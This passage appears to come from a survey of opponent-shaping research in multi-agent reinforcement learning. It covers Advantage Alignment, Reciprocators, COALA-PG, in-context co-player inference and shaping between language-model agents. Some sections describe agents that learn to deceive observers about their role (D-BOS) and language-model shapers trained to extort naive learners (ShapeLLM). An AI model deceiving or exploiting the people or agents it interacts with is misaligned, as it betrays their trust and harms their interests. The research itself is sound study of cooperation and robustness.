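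In the negotiation game, two players divide items that they value differently. Each bids between 0 and 5 for every item and receives a share equal to its bid divided by the sum of the two bids, or by 5 if the sum is smaller. With two items, where each player values a different one at 5 and the other at 1, both players earn 3 if they bid 5 for everything and 4.33 if they bid 5 for their preferred item and 1 for the other. If only one player bids 5 for everything, it earns 4.67 and its opponent earns 2.67, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

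PPO agents learned to bid high for everything. PPO agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards cooperated with each other, but ordinary PPO agents exploited them. Pairs of Advantage Alignment agents began with high bids and gradually became more restrained, and Advantage Alignment agents were not exploited by a constant high bidder. Training was unstable, and Duque and colleagues chose the saved version with the best return.

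The largest test was Commons Harvest, from a suite of multi-agent games called Melting Pot. Seven players each see only part of a map with six apple bushes. Apples grow back only if others remain nearby, so greedy picking destroys the bushes. In the evaluation, five copies of the trained agent shared the map with two greedy exploiters. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an exploiter trained for a billion steps scores 1, Advantage Alignment averaged 1.63. No baseline scored above 0.94; these included PPO, three other standard methods and several versions that encourage cooperation. The 1.63 comes from the best of ten training runs, as the contest's rules specify.

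The best agent, with $\beta = 1$, was less generous than the word "cooperative" suggests, since it guarded its own bush and zapped intruders. At $\beta = 0.5$, most runs learned to eat as fast as possible. At $\beta = 2$, agents moved between bushes and left some apples on each. This gave the highest joint return when they played each other, but they did poorly in the evaluation because greedy players exploited them.

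### A climate investment game

Advantage Alignment extends easily to more players and larger policies because it only modifies an advantage. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to language models. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applies it to InvestESG, a 100-year simulation in which five companies decide how much capital to spend on limiting climate change and three investors decide which companies to fund.

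The original simulator posed little social dilemma. PPO agents ended with about the same total wealth and mitigation spending even when investors cared almost only about environmental scores. When the researchers made mitigation 70 times as effective, markets with environmentally minded investors became richer, so selfish play did reduce total wealth.

Advantage Alignment agents reached the highest total wealth in the modified game. They spent much less on mitigation than the PPO agents but ended with the same climate risk. This is good evidence that the method works with eight players in two roles. It provides little information about real investment policy, because the dilemma appears only when mitigation is far more effective than in the original calibration.

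### Reciprocity as a reward

The agents in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, called Reciprocators, use a similar product but add it to the agent's reward. A Reciprocator estimates how much each action changes the other player's expected return compared with that player's average action. It keeps a running balance, which rises when the opponent helps it and falls when it helps the opponent. Its extra reward in each step is

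$$\text{balance so far} \times \text{effect of its own action on the opponent's return}.$$

The Reciprocator is therefore rewarded for helping an opponent it owes and for hurting one that owes it. It counts only the opponent's influence and subtracts what it has already repaid, whereas the past advantage in Advantage Alignment also includes what agent 1 gained by its own moves.

The Reciprocator learns at the same time as its opponent, with no self-play beforehand. The naive learner's return in the iterated prisoner's dilemma depended heavily on its partner:

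| Partner | Partner's return | Naive learner's return |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| M-FOS | −0.65 | −1.88 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| Reciprocator | −1.03 | −1.06 |

The Reciprocator earned less than M-FOS, but the learner earned almost as much as the Reciprocator did. In the Coin Game, the Reciprocator also taught a PPO learner to prefer the learner's own coins, and both players earned positive returns. M-FOS mostly took coins before the learner could reach them.

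LOLA agents learned reciprocity, whereas the Reciprocator's designers built it into the reward and chose its weight by hand. The Reciprocator's reciprocity can also fade once a naive learner cooperates predictably. The learner's actions no longer differ from the expected ones, so the balance stops growing and the Reciprocator starts to defect. The learner then defects more, the extra reward brings cooperation back, and the cycle repeats.

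### Steering what observers believe

Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, studied games such as Avalon, in which players have secret roles. Their method, D-BOS, shapes what other players believe about the agent's role. If an observer gives role $z$ probability $b^z_t$ and then sees action $a_t$, Bayes' rule gives

$$b^z_{t+1} = \frac{\pi(a_t\mid o_t,z)\,b^z_t}{\sum_{z'}\pi(a_t\mid o_t,z')\,b^{z'}_t},$$

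where $\pi(a_t\mid o_t,z)$ is the probability that a player in role $z$ would take that action after observing $o_t$. Suppose an observer thinks a player is equally likely to be an ally or a traitor. If allies take some action 80% of the time and traitors 20%, seeing it raises the probability of "ally" to 0.8. If traitors learn to take it 60% of the time, the same action raises the probability only to 0.57.

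D-BOS differentiates through several such updates and moves the policy towards beliefs that a second network predicts will be valuable. The game's rewards therefore determine whether the agent hides or reveals its role. D-BOS outperformed PPO and an earlier method that always rewards deception, with the largest gains in games that mix allies and adversaries.

Sane and colleagues' mathematics also covers LOLA, because it applies to any opponent whose internal state changes by a differentiable rule. The result is LOLA if the state is the opponent's parameters and the rule is a naive gradient step, and D-BOS if the state is a belief and the rule is Bayes' rule. A belief about a few roles consists of only a few numbers, so it takes much less computation to track than the opponent's parameters. But D-BOS changes what observers infer during an episode, while LOLA changes the policy they will use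 in later episodes.

### Who tried to exploit them

Researchers claim that several of these methods produce agents that cooperate and are hard to exploit, but the opponents used to test this vary widely.

| Method | Finished policies | Opponents still learning | Opponent optimised against the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeVa | | Naive, LOLA, M-MAML | Trained exploiters, in the dilemma |
| Best Response Shaping | Always cooperate, always defect, POLA | | Tree search, in the Coin Game |
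| LOQA | Always cooperate, always defect, POLA, M-FOS | | None reported |
| Advantage Alignment | The same, LOQA, PPO, greedy exploiters | | None reported |
| Reciprocator | | Naive, LOLA, M-MAML | M-FOS, in the dilemma |

An opponent that always defects is a weak exploiter, because the agent can protect itself by defecting too. A good exploiter cooperates just enough to keep the agent cooperating. In *Best Response Shaping*, Aghajohari and colleagues approximated such an exploiter with a tree search that, before each move, simulates many continuations of the game with the agent's policy held fixed.

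The two tests ranked the agents in opposite orders. Against constant defection, POLA lost 0.03 per step and the Best Response Shaping agent lost 0.11. But the tree search earned more against POLA by sometimes defecting than it would have by always cooperating, while it cooperated fully with the Best Response Shaping agent. POLA often did not punish isolated defections. When POLA had cooperated and the other agent had defected, POLA retaliated 31% of the time. The Best Response Shaping agent retaliated 84% of the time when the roles were reversed.

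LOQA's loss of 0.05 to a constant defector therefore doesn't show that it would withstand a trained exploiter, and the same is true of Advantage Alignment. The greedy players in Commons Harvest are a harder test, but they had not trained against the agents they played.

In the MeVa experiments, exploiters were trained against the method's policies throughout learning. The policies' resistance to exploitation depended on technical details. They were easier to exploit when the value network predicted a single average instead of a range of outcomes, and the researchers could not explain why.

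These exploiters all faced trained policies, but an opponent might still be able to steer an agent during training even if its final policy resists exploitation. Only the Reciprocator was tested against an opponent that had trained against its whole learning process. That opponent, M-FOS, scored −0.98 to the Reciprocator's −1.06, slightly better than it would have done under mutual cooperation. In the same round robin, however, M-FOS only drew with LOLA, which a version of M-FOS trained by genetic algorithm had exploited heavily. A stronger search might also find more to exploit in the Reciprocator.

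## How extortion turns into cooperation in mixed populations (2024–2026)

Shapers have had mixed results against each other. LOLA and M-FOS pairs cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but LOLA pairs crash in Chicken, and two Good Shepherds earn nothing from each other. Meulemans and colleagues proposed an explanation for the cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. They suggested that an agent first learns to extort partners that adapt, and when two such agents then train against each other, each one's extortion gives the other a reason to cooperate. They built a new shaping method to test this with neural networks.

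### Learners that update in batches

A naive learner with a neural network usually plays a batch of episodes in parallel and takes one step based on their average, because the result of a single episode is too noisy. In a batch of 16, each game supplies only a sixteenth of the learner's next update, which dilutes the shaper's influence through that game. But the updated learner then plays the next episode in all 16 games, so the shaper benefits from the small change 16 times.

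Suppose a shaper plays 16 games with a learner and gives up 1 point in one of them to reward the learner for cooperating. The learner becomes slightly more cooperative, which later earns the shaper 3/16 of a point in each of the 16 games. These gains total 3 points, so the sacrifice is worth making. An ordinary policy gradient treats each game separately, so it weighs the 1-point loss against only the later gain of 3/16 in the same game and trains the shaper not to make the sacrifice.

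COALA-PG, short for co-agent learning-aware policy gradients, does the accounting over the whole batch. With $B$ parallel games, $M$ episodes in a learning run and $T$ rounds in an episode, the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{l=1}^{MT}\nabla_{\phi}\log\pi(a_l^b\mid h_l^b)\Big(\frac1B\sum_{l'=l}^{m_lT} r_{l'}^{b}+\frac1B\sum_{b'=1}^{B}\;\sum_{l'=m_lT+1}^{MT} r_{l'}^{b'}\Big)\Big].$$

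$\phi$ denotes the shaper's parameters, $a_l^b$ is the shaper's action in round $l$ of game $b$, $h_l^b$ is everything the shaper has seen in that game since the run began, $r$ is its reward, and $m_l$ is the number of the current episode. The first sum in the large brackets covers the rest of the current episode in the same game, because a move can't affect the other games until the learner updates. The second covers all later episodes in all the games. Both are multiplied by $1/B$, so in the example the loss counts as 1/16 and the gain as 3/16.

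Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed M-FOS's update from the published code and concluded that it lacks the first of these two factors. In the update, the loss counts as 1 and the gain as 3/16, and the imbalance grows with batch size. This bias applies to the policy-gradient version that Lu and colleagues used in the Coin Game. Their matrix-game results came from exact returns, without batches.

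COALA-PG needs neither second derivatives nor access to the learner's parameters or learning rule. Its agent, like SHAPER's, is a single recurrent network that reads the history of the whole run, but it trains by policy gradient instead of evolution strategies. Training still requires many learners. Meulemans and colleagues trained one shaper against naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma using 3,000 updates with 128 opponents each, or 384,000 complete learning runs.

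### Two extortioners train against each other

The explanation came from a simpler setting with memory-one policies and exact gradients. Against naive learners alone, the shapers learned extortion, even when they started by always defecting. In 64 runs, the learned policies, unlike random policies, were close to the zero-determinant strategies of Press and Dyson. Meulemans and colleagues then trained these shapers against each other, and their extortionate policies became cooperative.

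Two extortioners with fixed policies earn no more than two defectors, but each extortioner's policy rewards the other player for cooperating, which a defector's doesn't. In these experiments, mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. A simple extortioner with a factor of 3 cooperates with probability 5/7 after the other player cooperates and never after the other player defects. A player who always cooperates with it gets 2 × 5/7 − 1 = 3/7, while the extortioner gets 2 − 5/7 = 9/7. Each act of cooperation lowers the cooperator's payoff by 1 but brings back 2 × 5/7, or about 1.43. If both players use this policy, each gets a higher return by cooperating more, so ordinary gradient ascent makes both more cooperative.

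Random policies rarely reward cooperation this strongly, but a policy must do so to extort a naive learner. Training against naive learners therefore brings both players past the threshold before they play each other. This would also explain why the M-FOS schedule works, since it starts with naive opponents and ends with other shapers.

### Why constant defection stops being an equilibrium

Agents can also train in a mixed pool, where each update combines the gradient for shaping naive learners with the gradient from playing against another learning-aware agent. Across 32 runs, mixed pools reached cooperation, while pools of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection.

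All-shaper pools fail because an agent learns to shape by playing with a partner that updates during the run, and these pools have no such partners. COALA-PG agents update their weights only between runs, so without naive learners in the pool, no agent can observe how its moves affect another agent's learning. With memory-one policies, the update that one shaper makes against another is exactly the naive update, so the pool is in effect a group of naive learners and reaches the same outcome.

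Naive learners make it possible for a constant defector to stop always defecting. The table shows what happens if such an agent raises one of its five cooperation probabilities slightly above zero.

| Situation | When it arises for a constant defector | Effect of sometimes cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| First round | Always | Costs 1, whatever the learner does |
| Both cooperated | Never | None |
| Only the defector cooperated | Never | None |
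| Only the other player cooperated | Only against partners that sometimes cooperate | Rewards cooperation |
| Both defected | Against everyone | Rewards defection |

Only the fourth change helps, because it slows the naive learner's shift to defection and the agent benefits from the additional cooperation for the rest of the run. Against another constant defector, the change has no effect because the situation never comes up. A numerical check by Meulemans and colleagues confirmed that the gradient would change only this probability, for any nonzero weight on naive learners. Mutual defection is therefore not a Nash equilibrium of the mixed pool.

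In another experiment, agents that began with about a 1% chance of cooperating in every situation quickly learned to shape naive learners. They took longer to cooperate fully with each other because the shaping gradient contains no incentive to cooperate in the first round. Once both agents reciprocated, playing each other supplied that incentive, and cooperation rose abruptly.

Mutual tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium of the mixed pool either. Agents that started from it moved to a policy that shapes naive learners faster, though they still cooperated fully with each other.

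### How far LOLA should look ahead

Pairs of LOLA agents cooperate even when the pool contains no naive learners. Meulemans and colleagues attribute this to each agent simulating the other as a naive learner that starts from the other's current policy.

If the agent simulates only a few updates, the simulated learner stays close to the real opponent, so the agent learns both how to shape a naive learner and how to respond to the opponent's actual policy, much as it would in a mixed pool. If it simulates many updates, the simulated learner has already learned to cooperate under extortion, so the agent trains against a much more cooperative partner than the one it faces.

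Experiments with exact gradients fit this account. Pairs of LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead, but earned less as the number of steps grew. At 20 steps their returns were low because the agents were trying to extort each other, not because they had learned to always defect. Meulemans and colleagues tested this by freezing one of the 20-step policies and training a new naive learner against it. The learner ended up cooperating on unfair terms, which a policy that always defects could not have caused.

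The remedy is also consistent with this explanation. Adding the ordinary gradient against the real opponent to LOLA's update raised the returns of pairs that looked far ahead. Pairs that looked further ahead needed more of it, from none at one or two steps to 60% of the mixture at 20 steps.

The look-ahead can also be too short. Willi and colleagues had found that LOLA pairs defect in the dilemma when the look-ahead rate is low, presumably because the simulated learner then barely reacts. LOLA's cooperation depends on an intermediate look-ahead rate, at which the simulated opponent changes enough to show that it can be influenced but still resembles the real one.

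If COALA-PG agents remember only the current episode, and their naive partners start from the other agents' current policies, COALA-PG estimates almost the same gradient as LOLA, but without differentiating through the partner's update. Unlike LOLA, COALA-PG also accounts for the noise in a real learner's batch and counts returns from the whole run, not only those after the last simulated update.

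### Neural networks in the dilemma

Meulemans and colleagues then repeated the experiments with recurrent networks. Each run had 20 episodes of 10 rounds, and the naive learners updated after every batch of 16 parallel episodes. Against naive learners alone, COALA-PG agents led their partners to cooperate early in the run and exploited them towards the end. Agents trained with the M-FOS rule defected from the start and earned less.

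The mixed pool held four learning-aware agents, each of which met a naive learner in three quarters of its matches. The agents had to infer from play which kind of partner they faced. COALA-PG agents learned to cooperate with each other and to extort the naive learners. The whole group defected under the M-FOS rule, and so did COALA-PG agents when the pool contained no naive learners.

An M-FOS agent could still learn to cooperate if its learning-aware partner used COALA-PG. When the two trained together in a pool that also included naive learners, they averaged rewards of 0.853 and 0.850 per round, where full cooperation gives 1. Another agent can therefore shape an M-FOS agent, even though the bias in M-FOS keeps it from learning to shape others.

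Meulemans and colleagues did not test COALA-PG against LOLA because they considered the match unfair. LOLA updates during a run, as a naive learner does, while COALA-PG updates between runs and can train against many fresh LOLA learners. The researchers therefore expected COALA-PG to extort LOLA. The slower learner would have the advantage, as the slowly adapting hosts did in the simulations of Hilbe and colleagues.

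### CleanUp-lite

In CleanUp-lite, cooperating takes many coordinated moves. Two players share a small grid with an orchard on one side and a river on the other. Each apple is worth 1 point, but no apples grow while three or more patches of the river are dirty. The game starts with three dirty patches and more dirt keeps appearing, so somebody has to leave the orchard and clean. A player can also zap the other from up to two cells away, which usually freezes the victim for five steps.

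A COALA-PG agent trained only against naive learners led them to zap less and to do more of the cleaning than it did. The river stayed cleaner and more apples grew. Although the naive learners still did most of the cleaning, they earned more with COALA-PG partners than with partners trained by M-FOS or ordinary policy gradient. The gap in cleaning time between the naive learners and their partners was also smaller with COALA-PG.

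After training in a mixed pool, COALA-PG agents divided the cleaning more fairly among themselves than agents trained by the other methods did. They also zapped each other less than agents and naive learners did in the first experiment.

Each naive learner in this mixed pool started as a copy of one of the learning-aware agents and then updated naively, because a beginner would have needed far too many episodes to become competent. The result therefore shows cooperation emerging with skilled but naive partners, unlike the dilemma, which used random starts.

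### Adapting within a single episode

The work described so far strictly separates naive learners, which update often, from shapers, which update rarely. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got cooperation without naive learners. Their agents fill the naive learner's role through in-context learning, in which a network with fixed weights adapts to its partner using the history of the game.

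The agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed player whose five memory-one probabilities were drawn at random. Agents received no label showing which type of partner they faced. Weis and colleagues tried two training methods, a standard actor-critic algorithm (a policy gradient that also learns to estimate returns) and a new method based on prediction. With both methods, agents learned to cooperate with other learning agents across ten runs.

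Weis and colleagues then rebuilt the process one stage at a time:

1. They trained an agent only against random fixed players. Cooperation pays against partners that reciprocate strongly, and defection pays against the rest. The agent learned to work out which kind it was facing and settled on the best reply within the episode.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it. The frozen agent's weights never changed, but its habit of looking for the best reply made it as easy to lead as a naive learner.
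3. They let two extortioners from the second stage train against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more as an episode went on, and the weight updates then reinforced this behaviour until both cooperated.

In the mixed pool, the random players keep the agents adaptive, which makes them open to extortion, and mutual extortion leads to cooperation. Each agent is a naive learner within an episode and a shaper across episodes.

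The actor-critic agents cooperated less reliably in the third stage. They also moved towards cooperation at first, but in some of the five runs they fell back into defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training. In the second stage, the actor-critic extortioner had earned about 1.25 per round, compared with about 0.9 for the prediction-based one. The actor-critic agent's uneven play suggested a complicated trick against one particular opponent rather than regular extortion. The prediction-based extortioner did better than its partner, but earned less than the 1 per round it would have got from mutual cooperation.

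### Two ways to lose the cooperation

Weis and colleagues also removed parts of the set-up to see what the cooperation depended on. In one test, they told each agent at the start of a game whom it was playing, giving it all five probabilities for a fixed player or a marker for a learning agent. The agents ended in mutual defection. An agent with this information doesn't have to infer anything from its partner's moves, so it has no need to adapt during play, and an agent that doesn't adapt can't be extorted into cooperating.

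In the other test, Weis and colleagues removed the fixed players, and the agents again ended in mutual defection. They also replaced the prediction-based agents' initial training data, which had come from games between random memory-one players, with random moves. The actor-critic agents had no such initial data and also defected, so removing the fixed players is probably enough to explain the result.

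The first test is more worrying for applications, because agents that negotiate or trade will often know whose agent they are dealing with. But Weis and colleagues gave their agents complete descriptions of the fixed players, which is far more information than a name, and didn't test whether a simple label would do the same damage.

### Agents that predict themselves

The new training method, predictive policy improvement, uses one network to predict everything that happens in a game, including the agent's own next move. To evaluate a move, the agent lets the network continue the game for 15 rounds, with the network generating both players' behaviour. It then shifts its predicted behaviour towards moves with better predicted results:

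$$\pi(a\mid h)\;\propto\;p(a\mid h)\,\exp\big(\beta\,\hat Q(h,a)\big)$$

Here $p(a\mid h)$ is the probability that the network gives to the agent's own action $a$ after history $h$, $\hat Q$ is the predicted return, and $\beta$ sets the size of the shift. Weis and colleagues used $\beta = 0.01$. If the network gives cooperation a probability of 50%, and its predicted return is 10 points higher for cooperating than for defecting, the agent cooperates 52.5% of the time. After 20,000 games, a fresh network trains on all the games so far, learning to predict the improved behaviour. The cycle repeats 30 times.

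The method approximates an ideal agent from *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. That agent assigns probabilities to "universes", each of which specifies how the agent behaves and how everything else responds. Its predictions therefore include its own improvement and the learning of others. Unlike LOLA, it doesn't have to assume a learning rule for its opponents, because it learns from experience how they change.

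The embedded agent also treats its own moves as evidence about which universe it is in. Suppose it plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a player that may be running the same program. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If the agent believes that the other player will make the same choice with probability $s$, it expects $2s$ from cooperating and $s + 3(1-s) = 3 - 2s$ from defecting, so cooperation is better once $s$ exceeds 3/4. A conventional agent treats the other player's move as independent of its own and always defects here. The embedded agent follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action with the best expected outcome when the action itself counts as evidence about the world, while the conventional agent considers only what its action causes.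 Philosophers disagree about which approach is rational.

If agents initially assign some probability to the universe they are actually in, their predictions become accurate, and in repeated games their play approaches a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. There, each agent makes the best reply according to its own beliefs, and nothing it observes contradicts them, though its beliefs about moves that nobody makes can still be wrong. The paper proves that for any deterministic policy, some set of beliefs makes that policy the best reply. For example, an agent may believe that deviating from its policy would be a sign that it lives in a terrible universe, so it never deviates and never learns otherwise.

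Weis and colleagues prove that if their agents stop changing and predict play perfectly, the result is consistent with a subjective embedded equilibrium, but this guarantees very little about cooperation. If two agents always defect and their networks predict this with certainty, cooperation has a predicted probability of zero. Multiplying zero by any factor leaves it at zero, so the pair keeps defecting. Without the fixed players, the same method did end in defection.

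Self-prediction isn't necessary for cooperation in these experiments either, since actor-critic agents without a self-model cooperated in the same mixed pool. The ideal theory may matter more for agents built on the same language model, which do resemble each other. But its convergence results assume exact Bayesian updating over one unbroken history, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* leaves open whether networks trained by gradient descent can approximate this.

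### Is this a scalable path to cooperation?

Weis and colleagues describe ordinary reinforcement learning with varied partners as a "scalable path" to cooperation. They reason that large language models already have what the method needs, since they learn in context and train on very diverse behaviour. The claim is well founded in one respect, because their set-up worked with a standard algorithm and needs no simulated opponents, second derivatives or nested learning runs.

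The evidence for scaling is thin, however. Weis and colleagues tested one two-player game with a small recurrent network of 128 units. The COALA-PG study also tested CleanUp-lite, again with two players. Neither study tested larger groups, although Souly and colleagues had found that a shaper's influence weakens as a group grows. Neither tested Chicken, where LOLA pairs had crashed. A later reconstruction of COALA-PG scored poorly in a tournament among learning rules.

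The cooperation also depends on the training pool continuing to include partners that agents gain from exploiting. Naive learners were the opponents in three quarters of the matches in the COALA-PG pools, and random players were the opponents in half of the matches in the pools used by Weis and colleagues. In the theory, any nonzero weight on naive learners removes the equilibrium of mutual defection, but neither study reports how small the share can be before training with neural networks fails. A developer could deliberately add such partners to a training pool. The resulting COALA-PG agents would cooperate with each other, but they could also extort any naive learner they met after training.

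It is also unclear how well the fully trained agents can defend their cooperation. They learned to cooperate by being open to influence, and an opponent with a fixed extortionate policy could exploit that openness. Weis and colleagues trained an extortioner against a frozen agent from the first stage of their reconstruction, but they do not report training one against the cooperators from the mixed pool.

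## Opponent shaping between language-model agents (2025–2026)

Language models can adapt to a partner in two ways. Training changes their weights, and within a conversation they can respond to what has happened so far with their weights unchanged, as the small networks of Weis and colleagues did. Experiments that pair a language model with a partner therefore study three different things, which are easy to confuse:

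| What the partner does | What changes in the model | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Steers the model's training | Its weights | Into later games, with any partner |
| Steers the model within a conversation | Its next moves | Until the conversation ends |
| Plays a fixed strategy | Possibly nothing | |

Fixed strategies can steer a learner, as Bully did with Q-learners, but they don't always. For example, *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) studies the internal workings of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model as it plays the iterated dilemma against five fixed strategies. The model's weights don't change, so its play can't show whether a partner could shape its training.

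### Memory in the prompt

Garcia Segura and colleagues (ICLR 2026) describe their paper as the first study of opponent shaping with language models. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. Players received a penalty for producing any token other than the two that stood for the actions, such as "C" and "D". Training adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

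ShapeLLM adapts M-FOS and SHAPER to transformers, the networks behind most language models. SHAPER stores its memory of earlier episodes in the internal state of a recurrent network. Transformers lack this state, so ShapeLLM puts the memory into the prompt. The shaper's prompt contains the rules of the game, followed by counts of how often each outcome has occurred so far, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3", and what both players did in the last round. The counts keep the prompt short but leave out the order of events. The naive learner's prompt contains only the rules and the last round.

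A learning run, or *trial*, has five episodes of 20 rounds, with five games in parallel. The naive learner updates its weights after every episode, using PPO on its 100 moves from that episode. The shaper updates only at the end of the trial, to raise its total reward over all five episodes. The shaper's outcome counts carry over between episodes, so they reflect how the learner's play has changed.

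### Payoffs with and without a shaper

After training, each pair played 100 games of 20 rounds. The table gives average payoffs per round.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Cooperative variant of the dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

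In the prisoner's dilemma, the two scores imply that the learner cooperated in more than 99% of rounds and the shaper in about 3%. The shaper scored above 3.67, the most that extortion can earn with these payoffs. During training, the shaper's cooperation rate first fell sharply, then held steady while the learner kept cooperating, and finally declined slowly.

The learner could have raised its score from 0.10 to about 1 by defecting. It probably failed to discover this because it had almost stopped defecting, so the 100 moves used for each update contained hardly any defections to learn from. Naive pairs get stuck in mutual defection for much the same reason.

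In matching pennies, the shaper won nearly every round, so the learner's play must have been almost perfectly predictable. The shaper's wins were split evenly between heads and tails. A learner that switched sides every round would fit both results. Garcia Segura and colleagues had cut the naive learners' learning rate to a tenth of the usual rate in this game, because at the usual rate even two naive learners playing each other fell into deterministic play.

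In Chicken, each driver gets 2 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. If they crash, each loses 5. The baseline average of 2.00 combines pairs that favoured one driver with pairs that favoured the other. The shaper learned early in training not to swerve, and got its preferred outcome almost every time. In Stag Hunt, the shaper led every pair to hunt stag, and both players gained equally.

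The cooperative variant raises the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and leaves the learner's payoffs unchanged. The learner would still get 4 by defecting against an unconditional cooperator, so the shaper must cooperate conditionally. Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs. That made things worse, because in any single round the shaper then gains by cooperating even with a defector, which leaves the learner free to defect. However, M-FOS had steered its opponents to mutual cooperation when rewarded with the average of both payoffs.

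### What the robustness checks rule out

The shaper reads more than its partner, which might explain its advantage. To test this, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners the outcome counts for the current episode. Both players still ended at 1.00 in the dilemma and near zero in matching pennies. In Chicken, the better-informed learner averaged 2.60 to its partner's 1.38, but the models' first moves depended on the letters that stood for the actions, and the letters used here had made the partner more likely to swerve. When the partner was given different letters, the better-informed learner got 1.00 and the partner 3.00. A ShapeLLM shaper got 2.99 against a partner with the new letters.

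The researchers also used the choice of letters to vary how cooperative the learner was at the start. The shaper ended with at least 3.95 in the dilemma whether the learner began by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Presenting the payoffs as a table lowered the shaper's score to 3.50 and raised the learner's to 0.53. When the prompt listed the actions in reverse order, both models began by cooperating almost every time, and some pairs never tried anything else until the researchers rewarded varied play early in training. With that change, the shaper scored 3.99. The results also held in games of 50 and 100 rounds.

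These checks leave two gaps. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a new shaper for each type of partner and tested it against the learner it had trained with. The results therefore show that the training procedure is robust, but not that a trained shaper could steer a learner it had not trained with. They also tuned the shaper's settings for each game. In the dilemma and in Chicken, the shaper's learning rate was a tenth of the learner's, whereas the better-informed naive learner had the same rate as its partner. Slow adaptation can act as a commitment, which may account for part of the advantage in Chicken.

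### Ordinary training makes language models greedy

Garcia Segura and colleagues mostly studied shaping as a means of exploitation. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Dereck Piche, Mohammed Muqeeth and colleagues at Mila looked for agents that cooperate and resist exploitation. They first asked whether language models need shaping, since the models learn human norms from text and might cooperate without it.

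They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in self-play with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a standard method that compares each sampled game with the average of similar ones. Each model tried to raise its own reward in three games of ten rounds:

- The iterated prisoner's dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B and no mention of the game's name, so that a model couldn't simply recall advice about it.
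- Split No-Comm, a version of the negotiation game from the original Advantage Alignment work, in which players claim shares of hats, books and balls whose values to each player are public.
- Trust-and-Split, in which players exchange messages before dividing ten coins. Each player has a private rock, paper or scissors hand. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1.

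Every model became greedy in every game. In the dilemma, the models were partly cooperative at first but stopped cooperating during training. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands truthfully but still claimed all the coins.

The payoffs in Trust-and-Split show how strong this tendency is. If both players claim everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 or 5 points depending on the hand, for an average of 27.5. If the player with the losing hand claims nothing, it gives up 5 points and the other player gains 50, which raises the average to 50 each. Averaged over both hands, a cooperating player gives up 2.5 points per round and its partner gains 25. By the reasoning that gave the threshold of 0.52 in the usual dilemma, cooperation would benefit a player here if its partner's reciprocity were only slightly above 0.1, but the naive models still ended at 27.5.

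### Advantage Alignment for a 7-billion-parameter model

Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with Advantage Alignment, which weights an agent's actions by its own past advantage and its opponent's present advantage. The original method estimates expected return with a second network, which tends to be unreliable with language models. They instead ran groups of games with the same random events, such as the same hands, and compared each game with the rest of its group. Their second change was to have the agent play about half its games against earlier versions of itself.

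Training requires the other player's rewards, but the finished agent is an ordinary language model that observes only its own side of the game. In the dilemma, it cooperated with copies of itself and with players that always cooperated, and it lost only the first round to a player that always defected. The table shows average payoffs per round in the other two games, with the first-named player's payoff first.

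| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, greedy | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Cooperator, greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment, greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment, cooperator | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

A greedy player gained slightly from meeting an Advantage Alignment agent instead of another greedy player, but much less than it would have gained by cooperating. Advantage Alignment agents also exploited players that always cooperated. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat produced similar behaviour in the dilemma but no robust cooperation in the other two games.

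The averages include both successful and failed runs. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, so the other six must have averaged about 46 of the possible 50. The failed runs eventually began producing text that broke the required format. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to another model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down in this way.

Without the shaping term, agents became greedy in every run, even when they trained against earlier versions of themselves. Setting the term's weight too high also caused problems. The term multiplies the two players' advantages, so the product is positive when both are negative, and an agent can then increase it by making its own results worse.

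### Training an exploiter

The original tests of Advantage Alignment did not include an opponent trained specifically to exploit the agent. Piche and colleagues ran such a test by freezing an agent and training a new Qwen model against it with ordinary GRPO. The new model learned to cooperate because the frozen agent punished greed. The frozen agent's fixed policy thus shaped the new model's weights, much as Godfather had led a Q-learner. They used only one training method and gave the new model the same base model as its target, so a stronger search might still find a weakness.

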